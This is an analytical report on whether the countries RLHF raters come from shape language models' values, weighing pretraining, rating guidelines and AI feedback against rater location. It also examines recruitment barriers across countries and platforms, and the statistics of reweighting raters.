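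For each of these cases, the researchers calculated how unusual the model's label was. They summarised the spread of these scores in three numbers, which they called the "ghost annotator". They made a similar summary for each human annotator in the 21-country offensiveness data from Davani and colleagues, then identified those closest to the ghost annotator. If age, sex and region made no difference, about 25 per cent of any group would fall in the closest quarter of annotators.

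Men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa had the lowest share in the closest quarter of any of the ten groups in 14 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. In most of these combinations, their share was about 21 or 22 per cent, compared with 28 or 29 per cent for women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania.

The 14 results are not fully independent, because all 16 combinations used the same human annotators. In 12 of the combinations, the figures are almost identical. They fit a calculation that counted each person four times, presumably once for each model, so the 12 may be little more than one result repeated. In the other four, the ghost came from the same dataset as the human annotators, and the young African men's shares were 13, 18, 24 and 27 per cent. The young African men had the lowest share of any group for two of the models, but were slightly closer than average to the largest Llama model.

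Lai and colleagues suspect that the cause is pretraining, the first stage of training on large amounts of text, because models from two companies gave such similar results. That is possible, but the models they tested had already been tuned to follow instructions, so later training could also have contributed. They also point out that these men were the largest of the ten groups, with 169 people, and conclude that adding more annotators from a region won't be enough to fix this. That doesn't follow, because the study found that the models matched some people better than others, but did not train any models on those people's labels.

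### Did African raters teach ChatGPT to "delve"?

The most popular claim about raters' location concerns the word "delve", which became much more common in scientific writing after ChatGPT appeared. In April 2024 the Guardian journalist Alex Hern popularised the explanation that AI companies hire raters in Africa because labour is cheap there, and that "delve" is more common in Nigerian business English than in British or American English. On this account, the raters rewarded the formal English they used themselves.

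Tom Juzek and Zina Ward have studied the wider question of why language models overuse certain words. Their first paper, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), considers several possible causes, including the choice of algorithm, an association between these words and scientific prose, human feedback, and settings that control how a model picks words. Comparisons between models were consistent with human feedback playing a part. But in an exploratory online experiment, participants seemed to react differently to "delve" than to other overused words, which complicates a theory based on that word.

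Juzek and Ward (2025) studied the question again with Meta's Llama in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. They imitated the rating process by asking people to choose between versions of a text, and participants tended to prefer versions containing certain overused words. This makes it more plausible that raters influence some of a model's vocabulary, but it doesn't show that African raters influenced ChatGPT's, since people in many countries may find "intricate" more impressive than "complex".

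The African explanation requires that enough people in Nigeria, or somewhere with similar English, compared or wrote answers for OpenAI, that they favoured "delve" more than other raters did, and that the effect survived training. There is little public evidence for the first condition. The documented work that Kenyans did for OpenAI was mainly sorting harmful text, which wouldn't train a model to use words like "delve", and Kenyan English isn't Nigerian English. The InstructGPT survey seems to have included only one African, a Zimbabwean.

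Researchers could settle the second point fairly cheaply by showing Nigerian, Kenyan, British and American raters pairs of answers that differ only in whether they use "delve", and asking which they prefer. Settling the first and third points would probably require OpenAI to publish its records.

### Pretraining as a rival explanation

A model that sounds American may have learned this from its raters, from the web text it was trained on before rating began, or from both. Web text represents some countries and languages far better than others. American text and American raters would often push a model in the same direction, so the model's behaviour alone can't show how much each contributed.

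Christian and colleagues showed that the starting model can have a lasting effect on a reward model. They had ten leading reward models, each built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, score single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Those built on Llama tended to favour words about individual achievement and freedom, while those built on Gemma favoured words about love and relationships. One developer had used the same preference data to train a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model, yet one ranked "Freedom" highest and the other "Love".

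The researchers found the same difference in Llama and Gemma before any reward training. They then trained their own pairs of reward models with identical data and settings. The gap was widest at the start and narrowed during training, but closing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. In one run, it stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from those built on Llama and Gemma after 100,000 comparisons. NVIDIA's multinational dataset has about 40,000 comparisons, so a reward model trained on it alone might keep many of its starting model's preferences.

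Christian and colleagues tested individual words and did not link the differences to any country. Llama and Gemma both come from American companies, so national culture alone doesn't explain a preference for love over freedom. But if identical ratings can produce reward models with different values, a difference between two chatbots didn't necessarily come from the raters.

Before tuning, Ryan and colleagues' models agreed slightly more with Nigerians than with Americans in the opinion surveys, which complicates the assumption that pretraining alone makes models American. The result may be partly an artefact, because an untuned model often spreads its answers fairly evenly across the options in a multiple-choice question. It therefore appears closest to whichever population is most evenly divided.

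### An experiment that could separate them

The experiment would use at least two base models and two groups of raters, perhaps in the United States and Nigeria. Both groups would judge the same answers to the same English prompts, with the same instructions and through the same vendor. For each combination of base model and country, researchers would train a separate reward model and use it to tune the language model. If the American-rated versions resembled each other whichever base model they started from, the raters would be the likely cause. If versions with the same base model were more alike, pretraining would be the better explanation. Both could contribute, and researchers could estimate roughly how much each did.

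The experiment would also need a comparison within one country. Two random halves of an American pool will produce slightly different models by chance, so only a larger difference between the American and Nigerian models would count as an effect of location. Each pool would need many people, because 100,000 comparisons from 20 Americans would mostly reflect the tastes of those 20. The candidate answers would have to differ in tone and values, or the raters would have little reason to disagree.

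The final judges should be new people in both countries who don't know which model wrote which answer. Ali, Bhatia and Zhang and their colleagues all used versions of GPT-4o to score some of their results, which is convenient but adds another trained model's preferences.

Zhang and colleagues' public dataset, Community Alignment, has 233,319 comparisons from people in the five countries they surveyed, and its candidate answers were designed to vary. Researchers could train a reward model on each country's share, although language would remain a problem because many participants judged answers in different languages. More simply, a lab that knows where its raters live could retrain a reward model without one country's ratings and count how many pairs of answers change order.

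## How much is left to the rater when companies write the rules and AI models do the rating?

If removing one country's ratings barely changed a lab's reward model, the reason might be that raters follow instructions. Companies give them written rating guidelines on what counts as a good answer and may turn away people who apply them differently. On this view, raters in Manila and Manchester both record the client's preferences, so where they live hardly matters. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that the client or a project manager often chooses which values raters apply. AI feedback seems to make location matter even less, because a model does the rating.

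### Hiring people who agree

The best-documented case is InstructGPT. OpenAI tested candidate raters on material its researchers had already labelled. Candidates ranked answers by quality and flagged sensitive content, meaning anything likely to provoke strong negative feelings. OpenAI then compared their choices with the researchers', using a flexible cut-off of 75 per cent agreement. Candidates also wrote answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers marked out of seven. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study".

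OpenAI also wanted a team that could recognise sensitive speech about many cultural groups, and asked candidates which groups they felt able to judge. But the agreement test worked against this aim, because it would have counted a disagreement if a Bangladeshi candidate flagged an insult that the researchers had missed.

Screening doesn't seem to have made the raters unusually alike, though. They agreed with one another on 72.6 per cent of comparisons, while a second group that OpenAI hired without the test agreed on 77.3 per cent.

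In another experiment, Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups' choices and tested them on the fifth's. The models correctly predicted 72.4 per cent of choices by raters they had learned from and 69.6 per cent of choices by the others. The small gap fits the idea that all the raters were applying OpenAI's preferences, but they also came from the same vendors and may have had similar tastes.

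High agreement among raters can't show which explanation is right. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue that if stressful working conditions pushed many raters' judgments in the same direction, checks that compare raters with one another would miss it. They have no data yet, but the same logic applies to raters who share a nationality. Agreement also depends on which data a company discards. NVIDIA reports very high agreement for its 2025 dataset, 0.89 where 1 is perfect, but Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to removing outlying ratings and comparisons with large disagreements.

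### What OpenAI's guidelines settled

OpenAI published part of the guidelines it used for InstructGPT's final evaluation. It asked raters to check that answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, and told them that when these criteria conflicted, "For most tasks, being harmless and truthful is more important than being helpful." Raters could still prefer an answer that was slightly less truthful or harmless if it was much more helpful and did not concern a high-stakes matter such as therapy or a loan application. OpenAI told raters to use their "best judgment" and, in borderline cases, to consider which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

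| Subject | What OpenAI decided | What the rater still had to decide |
|---|---|---|
| False premises | An answer should reject the idea that Hillary Clinton went to jail | How to treat claims whose truth is in dispute |
| International users | "The president" doesn't necessarily mean the American one | Which other assumptions are too American |
| Length | Answers shouldn't ramble | How much detail is too much |
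| Manners | Answers should treat people with kindness and respect | Whether a blunt reply is unkind |
| Advice | Answers shouldn't give bad real-world advice | What good advice would be |

OpenAI's instructions could reverse a rater's choice. Raters had to prioritize helpfulness when producing the training data, but truth and harmlessness in the final evaluation. Faced with a dangerous request, the same person might have had to prefer the more helpful answer in training and the safer one in the evaluation.

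The instructions may also have affected how the model wrote. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect it hedged partly because they had told raters to reward humility about what one knows.

Even so, raters with the same guidelines disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons. Some of this was probably carelessness, and some may have come from different ideas of what counts as rambling or unkind. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that people often form preferences on the spot from cues in front of them, so guidelines may have the most influence on people with no settled view.

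### How often principles leave a choice

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, tried to measure how much written principles leave open. They had GPT-4o apply 21 principles, such as rejecting cruelty and protecting free speech, and judge for each one which of two answers followed it better, or whether there was no clear difference. The answers came from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's 2022 dataset and from a safety dataset by Peking University.

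In 15 to 20 per cent of pairs, at least two principles favoured different answers, so the rater had to decide which mattered more. The rater also had to choose when no principle favoured either answer, so the total share of pairs left to the rater is higher. More detailed rules won't necessarily reduce that share, because adding principles tends to create conflicts and narrower principles apply to fewer cases.

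Location can matter most in these open cases. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) makes the general point that "avoid harm" and "respect free speech" include no rule for weighing one against the other. People in different regions differ in how readily they find a comment offensive, so they will probably sometimes weigh the two differently.

Buyl and colleagues also found that when the principles agreed on which answer was better, human raters still chose the other one in 28.9 per cent of cases in Anthropic's data and 14.4 per cent in Peking University's. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too harsh. The 21 principles weren't the raters' instructions, and Anthropic had largely let its raters decide for themselves what "harmful" meant. GPT-4o may also have misjudged some of the answers.

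### Whose opinion should a rater give?

Whether this freedom is a flaw depends on what the ratings are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three possible roles for raters: extension, evidence and authority. Suppose the question is whether a chatbot may repeat offensive words from a popular song. A rater who extends the company's judgment should guess what its staff would allow. One who provides evidence might report whether people in their community would be offended. A rater with authority casts a vote that helps decide the matter, even if the company disagrees.

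In Coyne's view, complaints about unrepresentative raters are misplaced if the raters' job is extension, which means judging as the company's staff would. The best raters for that job think like the staff and will probably have similar backgrounds. But a company that wants evidence of what a community finds offensive needs raters who belong to that community or know it well. Giving raters authority requires a random or representative sample of the population and a company willing to accept the result.

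Coyne classifies InstructGPT as mainly extension and Anthropic's 2022 work as evidence, because Anthropic didn't select raters for agreement and hoped to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd". If so, restricting the main rater pool to the United States is harder to justify for Anthropic than it would have been for OpenAI, because a crowd from one country is weak evidence of what people elsewhere consider harmful.

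Coyne also warns that a company can appear to share responsibility while keeping control, for example if it advertises its raters' independence but removes those who disagree with its staff. Raters may not know which role they have. Coyne argues that OpenAI's instruction to check for helpfulness, truth and harmlessness doesn't specify whether they should apply company policy, their own views or their community's. All 19 people who answered OpenAI's survey said the instructions were clear, but they may have understood them differently.

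Meta's Community Alignment dataset was closer to an opinion poll. Zhang and colleagues asked 3,603 people in five countries to choose the answer they preferred. The participants explained 44 per cent of their choices. One participant liked an answer because it recognised that "each child develops at their own pace". For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of answers, so researchers can see how opinion was divided. By contrast, Anthropic's 2022 dataset has only one rater per prompt.

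Meta still shaped the results. It chose the countries, used a model to write the answers, trained the participants, tested their attention and had people audit their explanations. But it asked participants what they preferred, so their responses are much better evidence of local taste than ratings by people a company selected for agreeing with its researchers.

A rater's own preference may still have little to do with their country. Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026), in *Label from Somewhere*, asked 30 Prolific workers to judge the fairness of short texts and say which parts of their background had influenced them. Which parts seemed relevant depended on the text. Some people drew on their own experience, others tried to imagine how someone else would feel, and many were unsure of their judgment, and a country code would capture little of this.

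The task encouraged people to link their judgments to their identity, so they may have found links that hadn't affected their choices. The task was also slow, with two rounds of judging and reflection taking an average of 32 minutes per person. The researchers couldn't reliably interpret answers in Spanish, so they excluded the two people who wrote in it, which meant that a study of how background affects judgment filtered people by language.

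### When a model does the rating

Anthropic's version of AI feedback, Constitutional AI, starts with a list of written principles. A model receives two answers and an instruction, such as to choose the less harmful one. Its choices then train a reward model, just as human choices would. According to an Anthropic statement that Buyl and colleagues quote, the model uses one principle at a time. Anthropic therefore doesn't have to rank its principles. If two conflict, the result depends on how often the model uses each one and how it interprets them.

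AI models can label data cheaply and without fatigue. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) reports that human evaluators had no significant preference between models trained on AI feedback and models trained on human feedback, at least for summaries and helpful dialogue. This doesn't show that the two methods teach the same values, because people in another country might have a clear preference where these evaluators didn't.

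The same paper describes AI feedback as "low-noise, high-bias" and human feedback as the opposite. That description understates the bias in human feedback if all the raters come from one country, because averaging their ratings doesn't remove the tastes they share.

Some of the models' biases are well known. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) lists a preference for long answers, sensitivity to the order in which answers appear, and a preference for text the model might have written itself. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) finds that AI judges may also give more weight to explicit logical presentation than users of online platforms do. None of these biases obviously comes from raters in a particular country.

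Adding a few human ratings to a model's may not change the result much. Suppose a model labels 10,000 examples of a certain kind of question and chooses the blunter answer 70 per cent of the time. People label another 500 and choose it 40 per cent of the time. In the combined data, the blunter answer still wins 69 per cent of the time. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) warns that such mixing may even reinforce the model's bias, and proposes a way to correct for systematic differences between AI and human preferences. If a lab based that correction on the 500 human labels, the location of the few people who supplied them could matter a great deal.

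AI labels have also spread through public datasets. UltraFeedback and Nectar, both from 2023, use ratings from GPT-4 instead of human raters. Wang and colleagues write that this improved on poor human ratings, but limited the datasets' quality to GPT-4's accuracy. OpenAI's terms of use can also restrict commercial use of such data. This gave NVIDIA a reason to keep paying human raters, whose work helped it release its own datasets under a permissive licence.

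Automatic checks can replace both human and AI judges in mathematics, logic puzzles and competitive programming, but raters' location probably mattered least for these tasks.

### What companies still ask people to judge

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA wrote in 2025 that leading open models from DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba still relied on RLHF. The developers who had introduced automatic checks also stressed that they still needed human feedback for other kinds of task. NVIDIA had an interest in making this case because it was presenting its own dataset, but reward models trained on that dataset did score about 10 percentage points higher than earlier ones on two standard tests.

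NVIDIA used human judgment even for code, asking raters whether it had enough explanatory comments and followed established style. In the multilingual section, raters were to penalise answers in the wrong language. Wang and colleagues also point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists, despite having the strongest models.

People also check the AI judges. Before using GPT-4o to classify the values in chatbot answers, Zhang and colleagues tested it on model-written answers that they had selected and labelled by hand. Its accuracy was between 80 and 91 per cent, depending on the language and the values. If such a test uses labels from only one country, it can make a judge look accurate when people elsewhere would disagree with it.

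Anthropic's 2025 statement about Claude 4's data workers and Turing's advertisement for American raters are further evidence that companies still buy human judgments. Neither shows how much those judgments influence the newest models.

### Where the raters' influence goes

AI feedback could remove the influence of earlier raters, or pass it on through the model that does the judging. Buyl and colleagues provide some evidence on this. They worked out how each judging model ranked the principles when principles conflicted, then counted the pairs it ranked in the opposite order from the human raters. A random ranking would differ on about half the pairs.

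| Judge | Difference from Anthropic's raters | Difference from Peking University's raters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 reward model, trained on the same ratings | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Mistral reward model, trained on the same ratings | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 25.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52.8% | 16.1% |

The reward models kept most of the raters' priorities, so a small group's judgments can affect the scores of far more answers than the group ever saw. The influence seems weaker in general-purpose models. Claude was no closer than GPT-4o to Anthropic's own raters, though how much their ratings contributed to Claude's training, if at all, isn't public.

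The three general-purpose models also had similar priorities on Anthropic's data. They mostly ranked support for democracy, human rights and non-Western views near the top, while the human raters put most weight on rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty. So the models were not simply reproducing the priorities of Anthropic's largely American raters. But GPT-4o had labelled which answers respected non-Western views, and people outside the West might disagree with its labels.

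There is less evidence that raters' preferences survive a further round of training. Buyl and colleagues used their reward models to tune small Llama and Mistral models, then asked the tuned models to judge answers. Neither came closer to the raters' priorities. But the Llama model went against agreed principles about two-thirds of the time on Anthropic's data, which is worse than guessing, so it may simply have been a poor judge. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that AI judges can pass on biases from their training data, and that these can grow over repeated rounds. Ryan and colleagues found that chatbots trained on GPT-4's ratings shifted towards American opinions. This may be an example, but the source of the shift is unknown.

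There is a stronger case that AI feedback gives more power to whoever writes the principles. Coyne argues that the principles in Constitutional AI are specific enough to contain some of their writers' preferences. The writers don't have full control, because how the model applies words such as "harmful" depends largely on the text it learned from before tuning. But they no longer need thousands of human judgments to apply their rules, and they can change what the model rewards by rewriting a sentence. The writers' location may then matter more than the raters'.

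In a variation called Collective Constitutional AI, the principles come from a group chosen to represent the public rather than from the developers. Whoever organises such a group still has to decide which countries its members come from.

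## Could labs recruit a different population if they wanted to?

Anyone recruiting people to write principles or compare answers can only choose from those they can reach. Some limits on reach, such as the embargo on Iran, apply to every American company. A lab can overcome others with enough money or time, and some exist only because a client or vendor chose them. To find out which kind of limit matters most, it helps to ask what would stop a lab from recruiting raters in particular countries.

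### Five countries

India, the Philippines, Kenya and Nigeria all have many English speakers who work online, and US law doesn't generally forbid American companies to pay them. Iran is different because of the embargo. The table covers the case of an American lab that has money and wants ordinary residents to compare chatbot answers.

| Country | US law | Payment | Open on Prolific | Known raters | Main obstacle | Kind of limit |
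|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | No general ban | Available | No | A fifth of NVIDIA's coding raters, 1,192 of Meta's | Client or vendor selection | Freely chosen |
| Philippines | No general ban | Available | No | 3.2% of NVIDIA's general raters | Client or vendor selection | Freely chosen |
| Kenya | No general ban | Available | No | A few in NVIDIA's multilingual section | Scale AI's withdrawal | Vendor's choice, some cost to get round |
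| Nigeria | No general ban | Available | No | A few in NVIDIA's multilingual section | Scale AI's withdrawal | Vendor's choice, some cost to get round |
| Iran | Needs authorisation | Blocked without it | No | None on record | Law | Binding on American companies |

Labs may have some ways to recruit Iranians even under the American embargo. A lab could ask the US Treasury for a licence, or hire Iranians who live in Toronto, though they may judge answers differently from people in Tehran. A Chinese lab isn't bound by the embargo in the same way, but it might struggle to find a bank willing to send payments to Iran.

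A Scale AI client that wants Kenyan or Nigerian workers has to find another vendor, sign a second contract and train new people. That takes weeks, but such vendors exist. *Data Annotation Contributor International*, a job advertisement reposted on a remote-work site, invited applications only from residents of 24 countries, including India, the Philippines, Kenya and Nigeria but not the United States. The job was general data annotation, so the advertisement is evidence that a company can hire in these countries, but not that people there compare chatbot answers.

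Vendors also set country lists for individual projects. Under Outlier's *Working Location Policy* (2024), generative AI projects are open only in certain countries, which may vary by project. Workers may have to verify their location with a government ID, and can then work only from that country. According to Techpoint Africa's *Outlier AI review*, Outlier supports 61 countries in total. Sanctions don't change from one project to the next, so most of the variation must come from what the task needs, or from what the client or Outlier prefers. Some location rules do have legal reasons, however. Handshake AI's *Working on projects from outside the United States* restricts where contractors may do paid annotation, and lists data security and legal compliance among its reasons.

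Prolific, the research panel that many academics use, excludes residents of all five countries. In November 2026 it accepted residents of about 40 countries and territories, none of them in Africa, according to its *Verifying your identity* FAQ. Eligibility depends on where people live, so a Kenyan with a British residence permit can join in London but not in Nairobi.

Prolific explains in its *Participant FAQs* that it can't confidently verify identity documents from some countries, which is a reasonable worry given the trade in false accounts. Payment is another obstacle, because Prolific's *Verification and onboarding guide* requires a PayPal account registered in the participant's country of residence and offers no other way to collect earnings.

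Other companies have found ways around both problems. User Interviews, another research panel, accepts people in India and South Africa, but not in the other four countries. The crowdwork platform CrowdGen offers PayPal, local bank transfers, Airtm, SWIFT, Payoneer and gift cards, though its *Payout options and fees* says that not all of these are available in every country.

Prolific can also change its list of supported countries. Prolific's *Product Updates* announced five new ones, including Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, and the company sometimes invites people from places it doesn't officially support. It keeps everyone else on a waitlist, which it uses to match its membership to researchers' needs, according to Prolific's *What is the sign-up waitlist?*. Researchers may not plan studies in Kenya because Prolific has no Kenyans, so Prolific may see little demand for Kenyan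 participants and keep not recruiting them.

A large lab can use a different supplier, so recruiting only from Prolific's list of eligible countries is a choice. Someone in Nairobi can't do anything about that list, and a doctoral student with a small grant can't do much about it either, especially now that Amazon Mechanical Turk, which had many Indian workers, has closed.

### PRISM's 33 studies

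PRISM is a good test of how varied a group researchers can recruit from one platform when they try. Kirk and colleagues looked for people on Prolific who spoke fluent English and lived in the country where they were born. They found 100,585, of whom 69 per cent were in the United States or the United Kingdom. All 6,584 of those in Africa were in South Africa, and 32 people were in Asia outside Israel.

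An open invitation would have filled up with Americans and Britons. To prevent this, the researchers ran 33 separate studies, nearly all of them limited to one country, and allocated places so that world regions would have similar numbers of participants. They allowed no more than 100 open places per country, apart from the large American and British samples, and balanced men and women where they could.

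The quotas partly worked. People in the United States and the United Kingdom made up 48 per cent of the final 1,500 participants, well below their share of the pool. The quotas had the most effect in small countries with an active Prolific membership. New Zealand supplied 77 participants from a pool of 389, and Chile supplied 65 from a pool of 416.

But even with quotas, the study could recruit only people who were on Prolific. Nobody in the sample lived in India, the Philippines, Kenya, Nigeria or Iran. All 18 participants from Asia outside Israel lived in Japan or South Korea, and 86 of the 88 in Africa lived in South Africa. About 65 per cent of the sample was white, and 99 per cent of the text was in English.

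Of the 118 PRISM participants born in Africa, 91 were born in South Africa, so the finding that Mistral 7B did unusually well in Africa is mostly about South Africans. Similarly, 94 per cent of the "Middle East" group was from Israel.

PRISM included 19 people born in Nigeria, nine born in India and seven born in the Philippines, all living elsewhere. Kirk and colleagues had tried to exclude people who lived abroad, because expatriates might not represent their home countries. Some got in anyway, in some cases probably because their Prolific profiles were out of date. The rule made sense for a study of national differences, but Prolific was closed to residents of Nigeria, so enforcing it fully would have removed the only Nigerians available.

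The main obstacle was the recruitment platform, rather than money. Payments to all 1,500 participants came to about £14,850, and doubling that sum wouldn't have added anyone in Lagos. To recruit there, the researchers would have needed another platform, with its own identity checks, payment system and ethics paperwork. A repeat of the study today might recruit even fewer Africans, because Prolific no longer lists South Africa as a supported country, although people who joined earlier may still have accounts.

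### Meta's 3,603 raters and 15,000 survey participants

Meta could choose its countries more freely. For the Community Alignment dataset, it hired raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India through a commercial data-labelling platform. The platform paid them between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. The largest group of raters was in India.

Two headcounts circulate for Community Alignment because Zhang and colleagues report both in the same paper. YouGov surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples. The labelling platform hired 3,603 people, and only their choices went into the dataset. Describing the dataset as the preferences of 15,000 nationally representative people mixes up the two groups.

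| | YouGov survey | Community Alignment dataset |
|---|---|---|
| People | 15,000 | 3,603 |
| Recruited by | Polling company | Data-labelling platform |
| Choices | About 300,000 | 233,319 |
| Prompts | 60, all prepared by Meta | 1,146 prepared by Meta, plus the raters' own |
| Nationally representative | Yes, on the characteristics matched | No |

The survey produced more choices than the dataset, since each of the 15,000 people made 20. But those choices covered only 60 prompts, with about 5,000 people responding to each. This makes the survey excellent for measuring how opinion divides but poor for training a reward model, which has to score answers on subjects that weren't in its training data.

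Meta wanted the dataset's raters to be representative as well. It gave the vendor targets for age, gender, education and ethnicity, based where possible on the people who use generative AI in each country. The vendor could usually invite the right mix of people, but a different mix finished the work. In India, 69 per cent of the raters were men, 74 per cent were aged 18 to 34, and 82 per cent had completed at least a post-secondary qualification. Older people in all five countries had so much trouble with the software that staff had to help them over live video calls.

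Meta's requirements made it harder to recruit a different population. The instructions were in English, even for people who would compare answers in Hindi or Portuguese, and the vendor screened out anyone without some English. Raters also had to explain their choices in English so that staff could check them. Meta and the vendor removed more than 350 people who repeatedly failed quality checks. These checks would have caught careless workers, but they might also have caught a few people with good judgment who couldn't explain it well in English.

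Meta then ran a second round of recruitment aimed at groups it had missed, and selected a subset of 2,215 people balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. Women's share of the Indian raters rose from 30 to 45 per cent in the subset. But about 74 per cent of the Indians in the subset still had at least a post-secondary qualification, and Zhang and colleagues warn readers not to treat the subset as fully representative.

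YouGov's samples in the same five countries did match on education. Its participants had a much shorter task and read the prompts in local languages, so the long task and the English requirement probably explain part of the difference. A company with Meta's resources can apparently recruit more than a thousand raters in India without much difficulty, but getting a cross-section of Indians to do hours of rating work is much harder.

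### Volunteers, voters and users

Unpaid feedback doesn't require a payout system. Someone whom no platform can pay could still volunteer, vote for an answer on a public website, or click the better of two replies in a chatbot. But other factors then determine who takes part.

OpenAssistant, a 2023 project to build an open chatbot, collected conversations and ratings from about 13,000 volunteers. Although it didn't need to send money to anyone, Zhang and colleagues report that its data is mostly in English and Spanish and count its contributors as unrepresentative. Volunteers have to hear about a project, care about it and have time to work for free. Someone who rates answers to pay the rent is unlikely to do the same job unpaid, so a volunteer project may lose some of the people that a payment barrier would have excluded.

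Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website where any visitor can type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Kirk and colleagues nevertheless describe its voters as a narrow community who submit many prompts about coding and other practical tasks.

"The PRISM Alignment Dataset" also compared its model rankings with Arena's, using the same statistical method for both. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM, while some open models, such as Zephyr, did much better. The makeup of the two groups may be part of the reason, but PRISM's participants also talked more about values and controversies, and they were paid. The comparison can't separate these causes, so it doesn't show that voters in other countries would have chosen different winners.

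Chatbot users are the largest potential source of preference data, and they are already spread over many countries. A lab can often tell roughly where its users are, so it could compare the responses preferred in Nairobi and New York without paying anyone in either city.

A lab can collect feedback from its users only where it offers its service. OpenAI's *Supported Countries and Territories* lists the places where developers may use its models through the API, which lets other software use a model. OpenAI may block or suspend accounts that use the API anywhere else. The list doesn't cover everyone who chats with ChatGPT, but it shows how a decision about where to sell a product also limits where feedback can come from.

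Users' choices are also harder to compare than raters' choices. Users ask about different things, as PRISM's participants did, and only some of them give feedback. A person who dislikes a chatbot's manner may stop using it, so the company will get feedback mostly from those who stayed. If this happens more in one country than in another, that country's remaining users will look more satisfied than its people as a whole would be.

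### Reweighting the raters a lab already has

A lab that can't recruit more people can give some of its existing raters more influence. Suppose that 900 of its 1,000 raters come from group A and 100 from group B, and it wants each group to count for half. Each rater's weight is the group's target share divided by its actual share:

weight for A = 0.5 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.56

weight for B = 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5

The 900 people in group A now count as 500, and so do the 100 people in group B. In training, the lab multiplies the penalty for each comparison by the weight of the person who made it.

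Weighting can change which answer gets a majority. In the earlier example, where 40 per cent of group A and 70 per cent of group B preferred answer X, the weights raise X's share from 43 to 55 per cent without the lab hiring anyone new.

The cost is precision, because half the result now depends on 100 people. Survey statisticians measure the loss by calculating an effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted people who would give an equally precise result:

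effective sample = (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights)

Here the weights add up to 1,000, and their squares add up to 900 × (5/9)² + 100 × 5², or about 2,778. Dividing 1,000² by 2,778 gives an effective sample size of 360. For an evenly divided question, the margin of error grows from about 3 percentage points to about 5.

| Raters in group A | Raters in group B | Weight for A | Weight for B | Effective sample |
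|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 900 | 100 | 0.56 | 5 | 360 |
| 990 | 10 | 0.51 | 50 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 0 | – | – | Impossible |

If group B has only ten people, each gets a weight of 50. If one of them is a Kenyan working through a Canadian's account, that mistake also counts 50 times. If group B is empty, weighting can't help. PRISM, for instance, has no participants living in India, so its data can't be reweighted to represent people who live there.

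A lab can also balance its sample by leaving people out. This is less efficient than weighting, since in the example the lab would keep 100 people from each group, for a sample of 200. But other researchers can use the resulting dataset without applying weights, and both PRISM and Community Alignment offer such subsets. Kirk and colleagues cut PRISM's American sample from 297 eligible people to 230 to bring it closer to the census. Some groups were still too large or too small by up to about seven percentage points, and the eligible pool had no Asian women aged 45 to 54.

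Neither method corrects for characteristics that the lab hasn't measured. If the 100 people in group B are all young graduates who speak excellent English, a weight of 5 makes them five times as influential but doesn't add the preferences of anyone else in their country. A lab that wanted to represent India as a whole would have this problem with Zhang and colleagues' Indian raters.

The lab also has to decide whether to weight people or judgments. The median Community Alignment rater completed 26 conversations, and the busiest completed 249. If the lab based its weights on the number of raters, the busiest would still have almost ten times the influence of a typical rater from the same country.

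### Default or decision?

The argument that infrastructure is the main cause is that a lab and its vendor can exclude most of the world without anyone deciding to exclude a particular country, such as Kenya. The lab asks for a certain number of comparisons in English by a certain date. The vendor uses the workers it already has, in places it may have entered years earlier to label pictures for self-driving cars.

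PRISM supports this view. Its researchers designed the whole study to include participants from as many regions as possible, and still had nobody in India or Nigeria. A team that cared less would presumably have ended up with a narrower group. Meta's results also support this view, since it had far more money and still missed its targets for older and less educated raters.

The opposing view is that a company with a large training budget needn't face the same constraints as a university team. NVIDIA's vendors found raters in more than 80 countries for *HelpSteer3*, and Meta hired more Indians than Americans. Anthropic had tried foreign workers and decided against them before it restricted its main pool to the United States in 2022.

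A rough calculation suggests that pay wouldn't stop a large lab either. In Christian and colleagues' experiments, 100,000 comparisons closed most of the gap between reward models built on different starting models. Collecting that many would take about 6,100 hours at the pace of PRISM, where the median participant supplied 19 comparisons and the whole task took 70 minutes on average. At $28 an hour, the lowest rate for Community Alignment, the raters' pay would come to about $172,000. Recruitment, checking and the vendor's profit would add to this, but even triple that would be about $516,000, close to the size of contract that Lambert describes as small.

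A lab can also have good reasons to recruit mainly in one country, though doing so is still a choice that people can disagree with. It may want raters who resemble its customers, or who can apply the company's rules as its own staff would. It may also doubt that it can check work in a language nobody on the team speaks.

For the largest labs, the second view seems stronger on which countries to include. Of the five countries in the table, only Iran is legally off limits to an American lab, and companies have paid people for data work in the other four. The first view is stronger for small research teams, and on who takes part within a country. No supplier in these cases has shown that it can get a representative group of Indians or Brazilians, including older people and those who speak no English, to spend hours comparing answers.

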